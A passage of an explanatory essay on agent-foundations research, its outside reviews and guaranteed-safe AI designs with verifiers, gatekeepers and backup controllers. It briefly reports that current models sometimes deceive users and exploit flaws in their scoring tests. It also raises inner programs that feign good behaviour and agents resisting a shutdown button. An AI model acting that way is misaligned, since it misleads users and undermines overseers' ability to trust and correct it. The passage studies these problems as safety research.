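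The drawback is that each generation reasons from weaker axioms than its parent, although self-improvement was meant to produce something more capable. A designer could start a million levels up the hierarchy of theories, and neighbouring theories may hardly differ in practical work, so the limit might not matter for a long time. But each new generation would still use up one of a finite number of levels, and the agent would have no general reason to trust another agent that reasons as it does.

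Letting an agent trust without proof creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. It trusts its future self to press the button, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. According to Demski and Garrabrant, any successful account has to avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. The positive results they knew of in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a set threshold.

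Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities might escape it, but he gave no positive result. A year later, Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful, noting that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) followed up Armstrong's remark by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Researchers say that such properties "tile", since each agent matches the next.

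One of their assumptions is that the agent knows its later choice will be the best one available. A follow-up research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption and derives that an error of size ε in the agent's knowledge of its future choice adds an error of ε to the final result, so a small misjudgement does not become a large one. But the note adds that this alone does not guarantee tiling. The error would also have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all the ways the agent might modify itself.

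### Uncertainty about mathematics

A proof-based agent is certain of what it has proved and has no degree of belief in anything else. Real reasoners constantly have partial confidence in things they haven't proved. Someone may know exactly what a program does, for example that it prints the 87,653rd digit of π, and still not know what it will print. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that logically implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the basic truths of arithmetic, so anyone certain of those truths would have to be certain of the digit.

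Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. They describe it using a stock market in which each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day *n* is the price of its share that day, so a price of 75 cents means 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems, for instance every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters on day *n*.

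A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell, based on all prices so far, to profit from bad prices. It is efficient if its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Each way *W* of labelling sentences true or false gives the trader's holdings on day *n* a value, *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ), where *T*ᵢ is the trade made on day *i*. The labellings permitted on day *n* are those that simple logic still allows, given the theorems published by then. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all permitted labellings, never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

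Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day may be down a few dollars by the time the deductive process outputs the theorem. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's profit grows forever, while the risk stays limited. A market that meets the criterion therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever.

The criterion weakens an older standard from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended ordinary probability theory by arguing that a rational person's odds should never allow a bookmaker a guaranteed profit. That standard is too demanding for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out only unlimited winnings by efficient strategies.

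Their main theorem is that for any deductive process, some computable procedure meets the criterion. The procedure lists all efficient traders, limits each to a budget and merges them into one firm, with smaller stakes for traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without that requirement, the procedure would fail on a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so every trader buys, and false at 50 cents or above, so every trader sells. With smooth trading, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on.

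The criterion implies that prices converge, because a trader could otherwise profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem is priced at $1. Even before the limit, the market learns patterns faster than it can check them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input *n*, the claim that the program will output one of these numbers is quick to write down but may take ages to verify. The market's day-*n* price for the *n*th claim still approaches $1 as *n* grows. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

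A logical inductor, meaning any reasoner that meets the criterion, also trusts its future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it now considers the statement at least about 95% likely. This is close to the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle prevents in agents that rely on proof. It is possible because the trust is approximate and lets the inductor doubt its future self about paradoxical sentences. But the trust applies to the later beliefs of the same procedure, and an agent that builds a successor also has to trust the successor's actions.

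Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner, and their procedure has 12 of them. It is inefficient, and they call its running time "abysmal", because it simulates a longer list of traders every day. It also cannot prioritize its computation, so someone interested in one conjecture cannot make it work on that conjecture first.

Its guarantees also include no deadlines. No formula can give, for every provable sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the price stays above the threshold. If one could, anyone could settle whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that is still below some threshold after the day the formula gives. The first search would eventually succeed if the sentence were provable, and the second if it were not, since the price of an unprovable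 sentence settles below $1. But no algorithm can decide provability in general. The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite stretch of days, so the market would still satisfy it if someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense.

### The five-and-ten problem

Even an agent with excellent beliefs has to turn them into choices. AIXI does this by predicting what would follow from each action it could take. An agent inside the world can have trouble doing the same, because it may be able to work out which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a choice that should be trivial, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

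The agent knows its own code and the code of its small world, where it receives whichever amount it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. To see a problem with this procedure, let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

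1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0 and takes the $5.
2. It receives $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. This reasoning establishes that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.

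So the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and *P* is true, but only because the agent acts on the proof. Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because it makes the mistake precisely when it has enough time to find the proof. An agent that acts on the shortest proof about both options does better here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the world is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one may not.

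Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty, because an agent judging an action it knows it will not take would have to divide by the action's probability, which is zero. A little uncertainty about the action makes the calculation possible, but does not make the result sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to end badly and keep turning left for a bad reason.

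Designers can instead make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns from experience. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, but it goes wrong when others can predict the agent. For example, a would-be security guard who steals once, on a random impulse that nobody could foresee, may get away with it, but an interviewer who is good enough at reading character will not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy. An agent that learned from the random theft would therefore misjudge the policy of stealing.

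The theory still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if a program returned something other than what it does return, and logical induction does not provide one. Before 1994, a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem is proved, a logical inductor's probability that it is false tends to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor would give reasonable answers about what would follow if it were false.

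The gap also matters when an agent deals with copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that plays against an exact copy. If the agent reasons only about causes, it treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. The copy does the same, even though identical programs are bound to act alike and both would have done better by cooperating. They wanted a theory that accounts for this link between the two moves, and asked whether it should extend to an agent that runs the same method in a different programming language, or one that behaves identically only 98% of the time.

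Bárász and colleagues answered part of this in 2014 with programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When it meets a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also blocks trust in a successor, implies that such a proof exists, so they cooperate. The program also never cooperates with one that defects, provided its axioms are sound.

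Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, covers a wider class of cases. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant give an example with cards. Alice draws a high or low card, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice pays *p*² dollars. When she draws a low card, showing it looks best because she then pays nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, so she pays $1 whenever she draws one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she pays 25 cents every time, so an updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden. The theory assumes, though, that her earlier self could foresee every situation she might face, and an agent much smaller than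 its world cannot do that.

### What a designer could guarantee

A designer might want to promise that an AI system running a power grid, and able to rewrite itself, will never cut off a hospital. With the descending series of theories, she could prove that the system and a set number of successors would act only when they had proved an action safe. This guarantee would hold from the first day, but only if her axioms and her description of the grid were correct. It would not extend to an open-ended line of equally strong successors. The system might also do very little, because it could not act on anything it had good reason to believe but had not proved.

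Suppose she uses logical induction instead. She could prove that no efficient strategy could profit forever from errors in the system's beliefs, but not that its beliefs about this hospital will be right tomorrow or by any particular date. If the system then chose actions by predicting what each would lead to, she would have no theorem that its predictions were reasonable. It might cut the power because of a spurious proof like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

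A designer would also have to worry about the system's parts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that pursues a goal. That goal may differ from the system's, and the program would have a reason to look well-behaved in the meantime. They call preventing this a big open problem.

Even a complete theory of reliable agents would not tell a designer how to specify good goals or how to make a system that lets people correct it. Soares and Fallenstein treat these as two further challenges alongside reliable pursuit of a goal. To study correction, they use a small test case in which an agent's preferences must make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. They had no satisfactory general solution.

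The results therefore describe good reasoning more than they help predict what any particular machine will do, especially a trained network that nobody designed to match the theory.

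## How did outside researchers judge the agent-theory programme?

Outsiders find this research hard to assess because they have to follow the mathematics and also decide whether future AI systems will reason in the ways it describes. Open Philanthropy made a serious attempt in 2016, while deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked the institute for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics and one with systems that reason about themselves. The funder recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Four of its technical advisers also took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Logical induction was among the five results but was still confidential, so only Christiano and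 Dewey reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

The outsiders and the advisers answered different questions, which Soares reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved understanding of reasoners that cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. Nobody asked them about risks from AI. The advisers judged how much the results advanced the institute's agenda, and whether more results like them would make AI safer.

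Both groups found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential compared with other safety research, though it was tentative about the potential. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

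The detailed objections appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Several concern "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. One reviewer noted that its running time grows doubly exponentially. A procedure that needs 2^(2^*n*) steps takes about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. The reviewer also suspected that no algorithm could tell how close an early estimate was to its final value, so anyone who had to decide soon would not know how reliable the estimate was.

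One adviser objected that the paper was more about strength than safety, since a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated. A system that meets the paper's standard could also assign complete confidence to something false, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning, which fixes a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out.

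Soares replied that the institute was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing ideals of inductive reasoning could not be computed, so even a doubly exponential procedure counted as progress. He agreed that "Inductive Coherence" was not compelling alone. Its method respected logical relations between statements, while the method in a companion paper on online learning picked up statistical patterns, and the obvious ways of doing the two turned out to conflict. Work on that conflict led to logical induction. The adviser's objection still applies to the later result, because there is no limit on how long its guarantees may take to hold.

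The reviewers made a notable exception for a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had turned part of the theory of trust between successive agents into working software. They built a model of higher-order logic, a language that several proof assistants use, inside higher-order logic itself. Their method assumes the existence of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that their existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. If a statement can be proved inside the model by assuming *n* such sets, the software can prove it outside the model by assuming *n* + 1. A self-updating program could therefore work through the descending series of theories that avoids the Löbian obstacle.

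The paper's outside reviewer believed this was the first general-purpose, machine-checked logic to support a series of any chosen length, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to an actual self-updating program. An adviser who also found the work impressive doubted that it would matter for safety, because he expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped.

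Before the reviews, Soares had put the chance of a good outside verdict on this paper at 10%, and the chance of a "meh" at 65%. He expected lukewarm responses to most of the work. The institute had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If so, the cool reception is weak evidence about progress. But the reception also left the funder with few ways to tell valuable research from research that only seemed valuable to the people doing it.

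Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, citing its own uncertainty, the institute's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and the benefit of having some researchers looking for ways standard approaches could fail. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. In 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

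### Dewey's estimates

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, between the two grants. He agreed that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of its reasoning that gave them confidence in it. His doubts were about whether the institute's research would supply that description. He gave rough probabilities for four claims:

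| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| Agent theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| If the theory matures and researchers do relatively little other alignment work, it will significantly help them build aligned systems around the time advanced AI becomes possible | about 20% |
| A mature theory will significantly help once other alignment research is taken into account | about 10% |
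| Learning to reason from human data is more promising than agent theory | about 75% |

Dewey considered the 10% figure the relevant one for decisions. It is not the product of the other figures. If he had assumed that agent theory could help only when learning from people was the less promising approach, the 20% would have fallen to about 5%, so he evidently allowed some chance that both would be useful.

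The programme aims at a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning. Dewey's estimate for applicability was low partly because he could not find a case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one the institute promised.

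Dewey also expected it to be hard to connect the axioms to actual machines. Engineers would have to approximate an ideal reasoner, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even a correct description might not be useful. Perhaps a neural network that predicts its next input approximates an ideal predictor, but knowing that might not help anyone understand how the network works or might fail. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017.

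He was also struck by how few AI researchers championed the programme, even among those who thought carefully about AI risk. He acknowledged that the institute's unusual writing and its position outside academia might put researchers off. He also believed the institute had made a very significant advance in decision theory that few professional philosophers had taken up, so a lack of outside support did not always mean the work was poor. But he did not think poor communication explained everything, because AI researchers had shown much more interest in other problems the institute had raised, such as how to specify values and how to make systems accept correction.

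Dewey preferred to train a system directly to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and check with a person. Dewey drew heavily on Christiano, who argued that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano also argued that a wide range of behaviour is good enough to start from. A system anywhere in that range would ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, which would lead it towards the right behaviour over time.

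This approach does not require researchers to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. Dewey thought that if a lack of theory did cause failures, some would probably appear in early systems, and researchers could then return to the theory. He acknowledged that a system might begin to misbehave only after it became very capable. He stopped at 75% because little work had been done on the approach, learned reasoning might be harder to align in systems far more capable than people, and some parts of agent theory could still prove necessary.

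Despite these odds, Dewey wanted someone to fund the work. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it, so a grant could make a real difference if the theory turned out to matter. The institute was ready to use more money, whereas many other safety projects also needed a lot of the funder's staff time. But agent theory seemed less likely to draw machine learning researchers into safety work, which Dewey considered the main benefit of his grants at the time. He thought the institute was about the right size to keep testing the idea and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

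Soares disputed the use of AIXI as a test case. He replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple explanations and searching through a tree of possible actions. He pointed instead to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and argued that basic theory like theirs often helps researchers see which formal tools suit a problem and whether they are getting closer to a solution. He expected a good account of uncertainty about mathematics to help AI designers much as probability theory already did.

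The institute's 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach* develops the comparison with probability theory. Neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, but they would have lacked the concepts to explain when their methods work. For instance, a system that gives some possibility a prior probability of zero can never learn from evidence that it is true. Someone who knows the theory can look for such zeros before running the system. The example supports Soares's claim that theory can reveal faults in advance. However, probability theory had proved useful in many fields before AI researchers adopted it, and agent theory had no comparable record.

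### Could a theory of reasoning be precise enough?

Dewey's doubts about applicability stemmed from a disagreement about what reasoning is like. Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be messy. He thought that reflexes drive most behaviour, and that they produce conscious deliberation and draw on it. If so, a neat theory of deliberation would leave out much of what makes a mind effective.

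In 2018, Richard Ngo wrote about the disagreement and called the outlook he opposed "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define as mass times velocity, with evolutionary fitness, which has no such short equation because it depends on an animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. Realists about rationality expect it to resemble momentum, so they find it natural to look for an ideal decision theory or a simple framework that describes intelligence in general.

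He later explained that he mainly doubted whether "perfect rationality", the limiting case, has a clear meaning. Some minds may be more intelligent than others even if it has none, just as one animal can be fitter than another although there is no such thing as a perfectly fit animal. If perfect rationality has no clear meaning, the study of ideal agents may start from an incoherent idea, and making the agents more realistic will not fix it.

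Abram Demski accepted the comparison with fitness, but pointed out that biologists have a theory of evolution even though they cannot calculate an animal's fitness from first principles. He hoped for a similar theory of agents. He also denied that the programme depended on a perfect reasoner. He said that this ideal came from standard decision theory and that researchers in the programme were trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for example, concerns reasoners that improve despite limited computing power.

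Rohin Shah's objection would apply even if such a theory existed. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that people working above it can ignore its details. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits involved. An imprecise theory can still guide decisions one layer away. Evolutionary theory, for instance, helps doctors understand why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But agent theory would be two layers away from an advanced AI system, with machine learning in between, and Shah did not expect it to be precise enough for both steps. Errors accumulate with each step, so a conclusion that depends on three inferences, each 80% reliable with independent errors, holds only about half the time.

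Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, answered that errors need not build up in this way if designers know how large they are. A computer can keep working after some of its transistors fail, because engineers design the layers above to tolerate those failures. Shah doubted that a theory of agents would come with error limits narrow enough to be useful, since existing theories of deep learning mostly lack them.

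Demski also had a different idea of where confidence comes from. He pointed out that security experts do not need an exact model of every attacker. They look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, which brings back the problem of connecting agent theory to machine learning. His reply is strongest against a theory that developers want to apply to an existing neural network. It is weaker if they are willing to design a new system to fit the theory, but then they also need a practical design.

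Issa Rice surveyed this debate in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), where HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent design", and later expanded the post into a paper with David Manheim. In the comments on the post, Wentworth wrote that he expected the problem of finding a theory for every agent to be "directly solvable". Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, thought this was too ambitious without at least some restrictions on the agent's design.

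Kosoy proposed to sort theoretical work by the guarantee it could provide:

- **Plan A:** a practical algorithm, together with a proof or other solid evidence that it meets a mathematical definition of alignment;
- **Plan B:** an impractical algorithm that is provably aligned, and informal arguments that a practical one is similar enough to behave as well;
- **Plan C:** rigorous models of every possible way to fail, and informal arguments that a practical algorithm avoids them.

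She compared Plan B to Q-learning, which is proven to converge on the right answer under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning imitates it but had no known guarantee of this kind. She thought a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A before building AI as generally capable as people. In practice, she would use the best plan available when competing projects became too dangerous to ignore. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about the institute's work, because each plan concerns the system people will eventually run. Theory still has a role after this exchange, provided researchers can say which algorithm it applies to.

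Ngo, once a prominent sceptic, has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now endorses something very close to the realism he criticised. His change of mind does not resolve Shah's worry about the gap between a theory of agents and a trained network.

### How Dewey's expectations have fared

By late 2026 the leading AI systems were neural networks trained on large amounts of human writing and then on human and automated feedback. No developer had built them from a theory of ideal agents. This supports Dewey's expectation that early advanced systems would not fit the theory, and his advisers' view that deep learning would make it less useful. It cannot confirm his exact figure, because the same outcome is also consistent with a 5% or 40% chance that the theory would apply.

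The evidence on learning from people is more mixed. Christiano was right that a system could form a good general idea of what people would approve of, and today's models can usually explain why an action would be wrong. But models still sometimes deceive their users or exploit flaws in the tests used to score them, so learning what people want has not been enough to make them act on it reliably.

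These failures do not directly refute Dewey's proposal, because developers have not followed it closely. He wanted people to endorse the steps of a system's reasoning, but much current training rewards a model for reaching a result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, regardless of the steps it takes. Dewey was right that some informative failures would appear before AI became extremely powerful. Researchers do not yet know how many of these failures a better theory of agents would have prevented, and the failures he thought might stay hidden in weaker systems are still possible.

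His estimates of 20% and 10% are untested because both assume a mature theory, and none exists. Nor has anyone tested the 75% claim fairly. Companies have spent vastly more on machine learning than anyone has spent on agent theory, so comparing the two shows more about which approach produces useful products than about which would produce a safer system for the same effort. Soares's central claim, that aligning very capable AI is extremely hard without a principled understanding of its reasoning, is also unresolved. Soares would have predicted imperfect alignment, but it is equally consistent with existing methods simply needing more work.

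### The institute changes course

Before Dewey published his estimates, the institute had begun to move away from its original agenda, shifting a large part of its effort early in 2017 to research that it mostly kept private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the part that had excited him most as an attempt to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align. They would not rely on gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. He reported that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main effort.

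Some readers took this as a verdict on agent theory as a whole. MIRI clarified that it was scaling back the newer project and still pursuing its work on agent foundations. It named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public research of 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames mathematically describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, lets an agent reason with sets of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. It is meant to help when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, as is the case for AIXI.

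The institute became more pessimistic over the next few years. It judged that its projects from 2017 to 2020 had progressed too slowly to offer significant hope, though they might still offer a "tiny scrap". It said it would commit fully to any new idea that looked much better. In 2024 it shifted its main focus from technical research to communications and policy, because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It set up a team to study the technical side of governing AI and kept some alignment research, but much less than before.

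The institute's change of strategy was a judgement about speed as well as the theory's merits, and it does not invalidate the theorems. Others have continued the work, and Wyeth, Hutter and Demski all published new results in 2025. Kosoy pursues a separate programme based on the mathematics of learning and hopes to prove safety guarantees for algorithms that developers could eventually use.

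## How would a guaranteed safe AI system work?

Even without a theory of how an ideal agent should reason, people may be able to check what a particular agent proposes to do. In a guaranteed safe AI system, a proposal takes effect only after a verifier has checked it against a world model and a safety specification.

The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give sets three conditions:

- the specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation;
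- the verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model;
- the world model covers every future effect of the system that matters for the specification, and over-approximates these effects where that is feasible.

Designers who are unsure which model or specification is right can use several at once, or give each one a probability.

### The parts of the system

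Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a tank, which must stay at or below 50 degrees. At each step, the system chooses a temperature change *u*, positive for heating and negative for cooling. The surroundings add an unpredictable disturbance *d* of at most 1 degree either way. If the temperature is now *T*, it will next be *T* + *u* + *d*.

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define each part of the design as a mathematical function. For the tank, the functions are simple:

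- **The policy**, π, is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action, here each value of *u*.
- **The world model**, *m*, takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. For the tank, it allows every temperature from *T* + *u* − 1 to *T* + *u* + 1 and does not specify which are more likely.
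- **The specification**, ψ, gives each policy a score from 0 to 1 in each world model. The tank's controller scores 1 if the model allows no sequence of events that takes the temperature above 50, and 0 otherwise.
- **The verifier**, *V*, computes the score or a set of values that contains it. It might return {1} after finding a proof, {0} after finding a way to break the limit, and {0, 1} if it cannot tell.

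The system qualifies if the verifier's answer is in the set the designers have declared acceptable. For the tank, that set is {1}, so a controller does not qualify if the verifier either finds a fault or simply finds no proof.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because the odds of some events are unknown. A designer can give the odds of a dice roll but perhaps not of what a human operator will do next. The model can instead list everything the operator might do, and the verifier must then establish safety in every case. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, which Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as accurate without being exact.

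The score also has a maximum, so a tank at 30 degrees scores no higher than one at 49. Dalrymple and colleagues require this because a system that can fully satisfy its specification has no incentive to go further once it does.

### From a proposed action to a permitted one

The gatekeeper stands between the AI system and the heater. At 45 degrees, a step might go as follows:

1. The AI system proposes *u* = +4, with a proof that the next temperature cannot exceed 50.
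2. The gatekeeper checks the proof. Since *d* is at most 1, the next temperature is at most 45 + 4 + 1 = 50, and the gatekeeper permits the action.
3. The heater carries it out.
4. A monitor compares the next reading with the model, which allows anything from 48 to 50.

If the system proposes +5, the temperature could reach 51, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper rejects the action. In general, the gatekeeper permits *u* only if *u* is at most 49 − *T*. This rule also blocks some actions that would have been safe, such as +5 when the disturbance is zero or negative.

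The monitor guards against a faulty model. A reading of 47 after step 3 would be well within the limit, but it would show that the disturbance had been −2, which the model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues want the deployed system to switch the AI off when it detects such signs. The gatekeeper must also allow for sensor error. If the sensor can be wrong by half a degree, a reading of 45 may mean a true temperature of 45.5, and the gatekeeper can no longer permit +4.

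Designers can also verify the whole policy before using it, by proving that it never chooses a value of *u* above 49 − *T* at any temperature. One proof covers all future steps, but it must account for everything inside the controller, which may be a large neural network. Checking each action at runtime is easier, provided the check finishes before the action is due. The framework allows both methods. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, Dalrymple (2024) suggests also using the verifier during training, so that a system never practises actions that the gatekeeper would reject.

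Software engineers already use simple gatekeepers, such as access controls that stop a program from opening certain files. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) recommends similar rule-based guardrails for AI agents. These guardrails can guarantee that an agent obeys a rule, whereas a guardrail that depends on a language model to write or apply the rule can offer only a probability that the agent will obey it. But each rule-based guardrail covers only a specific class of requirements.

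Even an ideal gatekeeper may have to reject some safe outputs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rules. In the tank example, that algorithm is a single addition. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block some permitted ones.

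### Why a backup controller makes the proof easier

Checking one step at a time is not always enough. Suppose the tank has a heater but no way to cool, so *u* cannot be negative. The gatekeeper would still permit +4 at 45 degrees. If the temperature then reached 50, the next disturbance could take it to 51, and no available action could prevent that.

The designers could require a proof that the tank will stay safe indefinitely, but the proof would have to cover every later choice of a complicated controller. A simple backup controller avoids this. Suppose it always cools the tank by 2 degrees per step. From any temperature *T* at or below 50, the next temperature is at most *T* − 2 + 1 = *T* − 1, so the temperature keeps falling. An engineer can prove this once, before anyone uses the tank.

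The gatekeeper then only has to show that the next action leaves the tank *recoverable*, meaning in a state from which the backup can keep it safe (here, at or below 50 degrees). If the tank starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leaves it in one, the limit holds for as long as the system runs. This is true even if the advanced controller is erratic or hostile, because the backup takes over whenever the controller proposes no action that passes the check. Ammann calls this arrangement the black-box simplex architecture.

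In this tank every safe temperature is also recoverable, but in many systems some safe states are not. Suppose the backup needs one step to start, and the heater keeps its last setting in the meantime. A setting of +4 at 45 degrees could then lead to 50 and, a step later, to 55. The gatekeeper must therefore check the temperature two steps ahead, where the worst case is 45 + 2*u* + 2, and permit a setting of no more than +1.5.

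The backup also has to cool strongly enough. If it cooled by only half a degree per step, a run of upward disturbances could still raise the temperature. If it cools by 2 degrees, the temperature would not rise even if disturbances were twice as large as expected. This margin is useful because the backup may take over just after the monitor has found the main model to be wrong. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose separate world models for the backup systems, with weaker assumptions, and a smaller core specification that the backup must still meet. They also point out that some systems cannot simply stop, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

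This approach works best when mistakes are reversible. A tank can cool down again, but nobody can recall a computer virus after its release or make someone forget harmful advice. For actions like these, a gatekeeper needs a proof about all the consequences that matter, however distant.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A **yes/no proof** establishes that something never happens in the model. The proof that +4 is safe at 45 degrees is of this kind.

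A **sound probability bound** is a number that the true risk in the model cannot exceed. Suppose the disturbance has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1 degree at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is at most 100 × 0.1% = 10%, so a controller that follows the gatekeeper's rule has at most a 10% chance of overheating the tank. The true risk may be far lower, because a large disturbance does no harm when the tank is cool.

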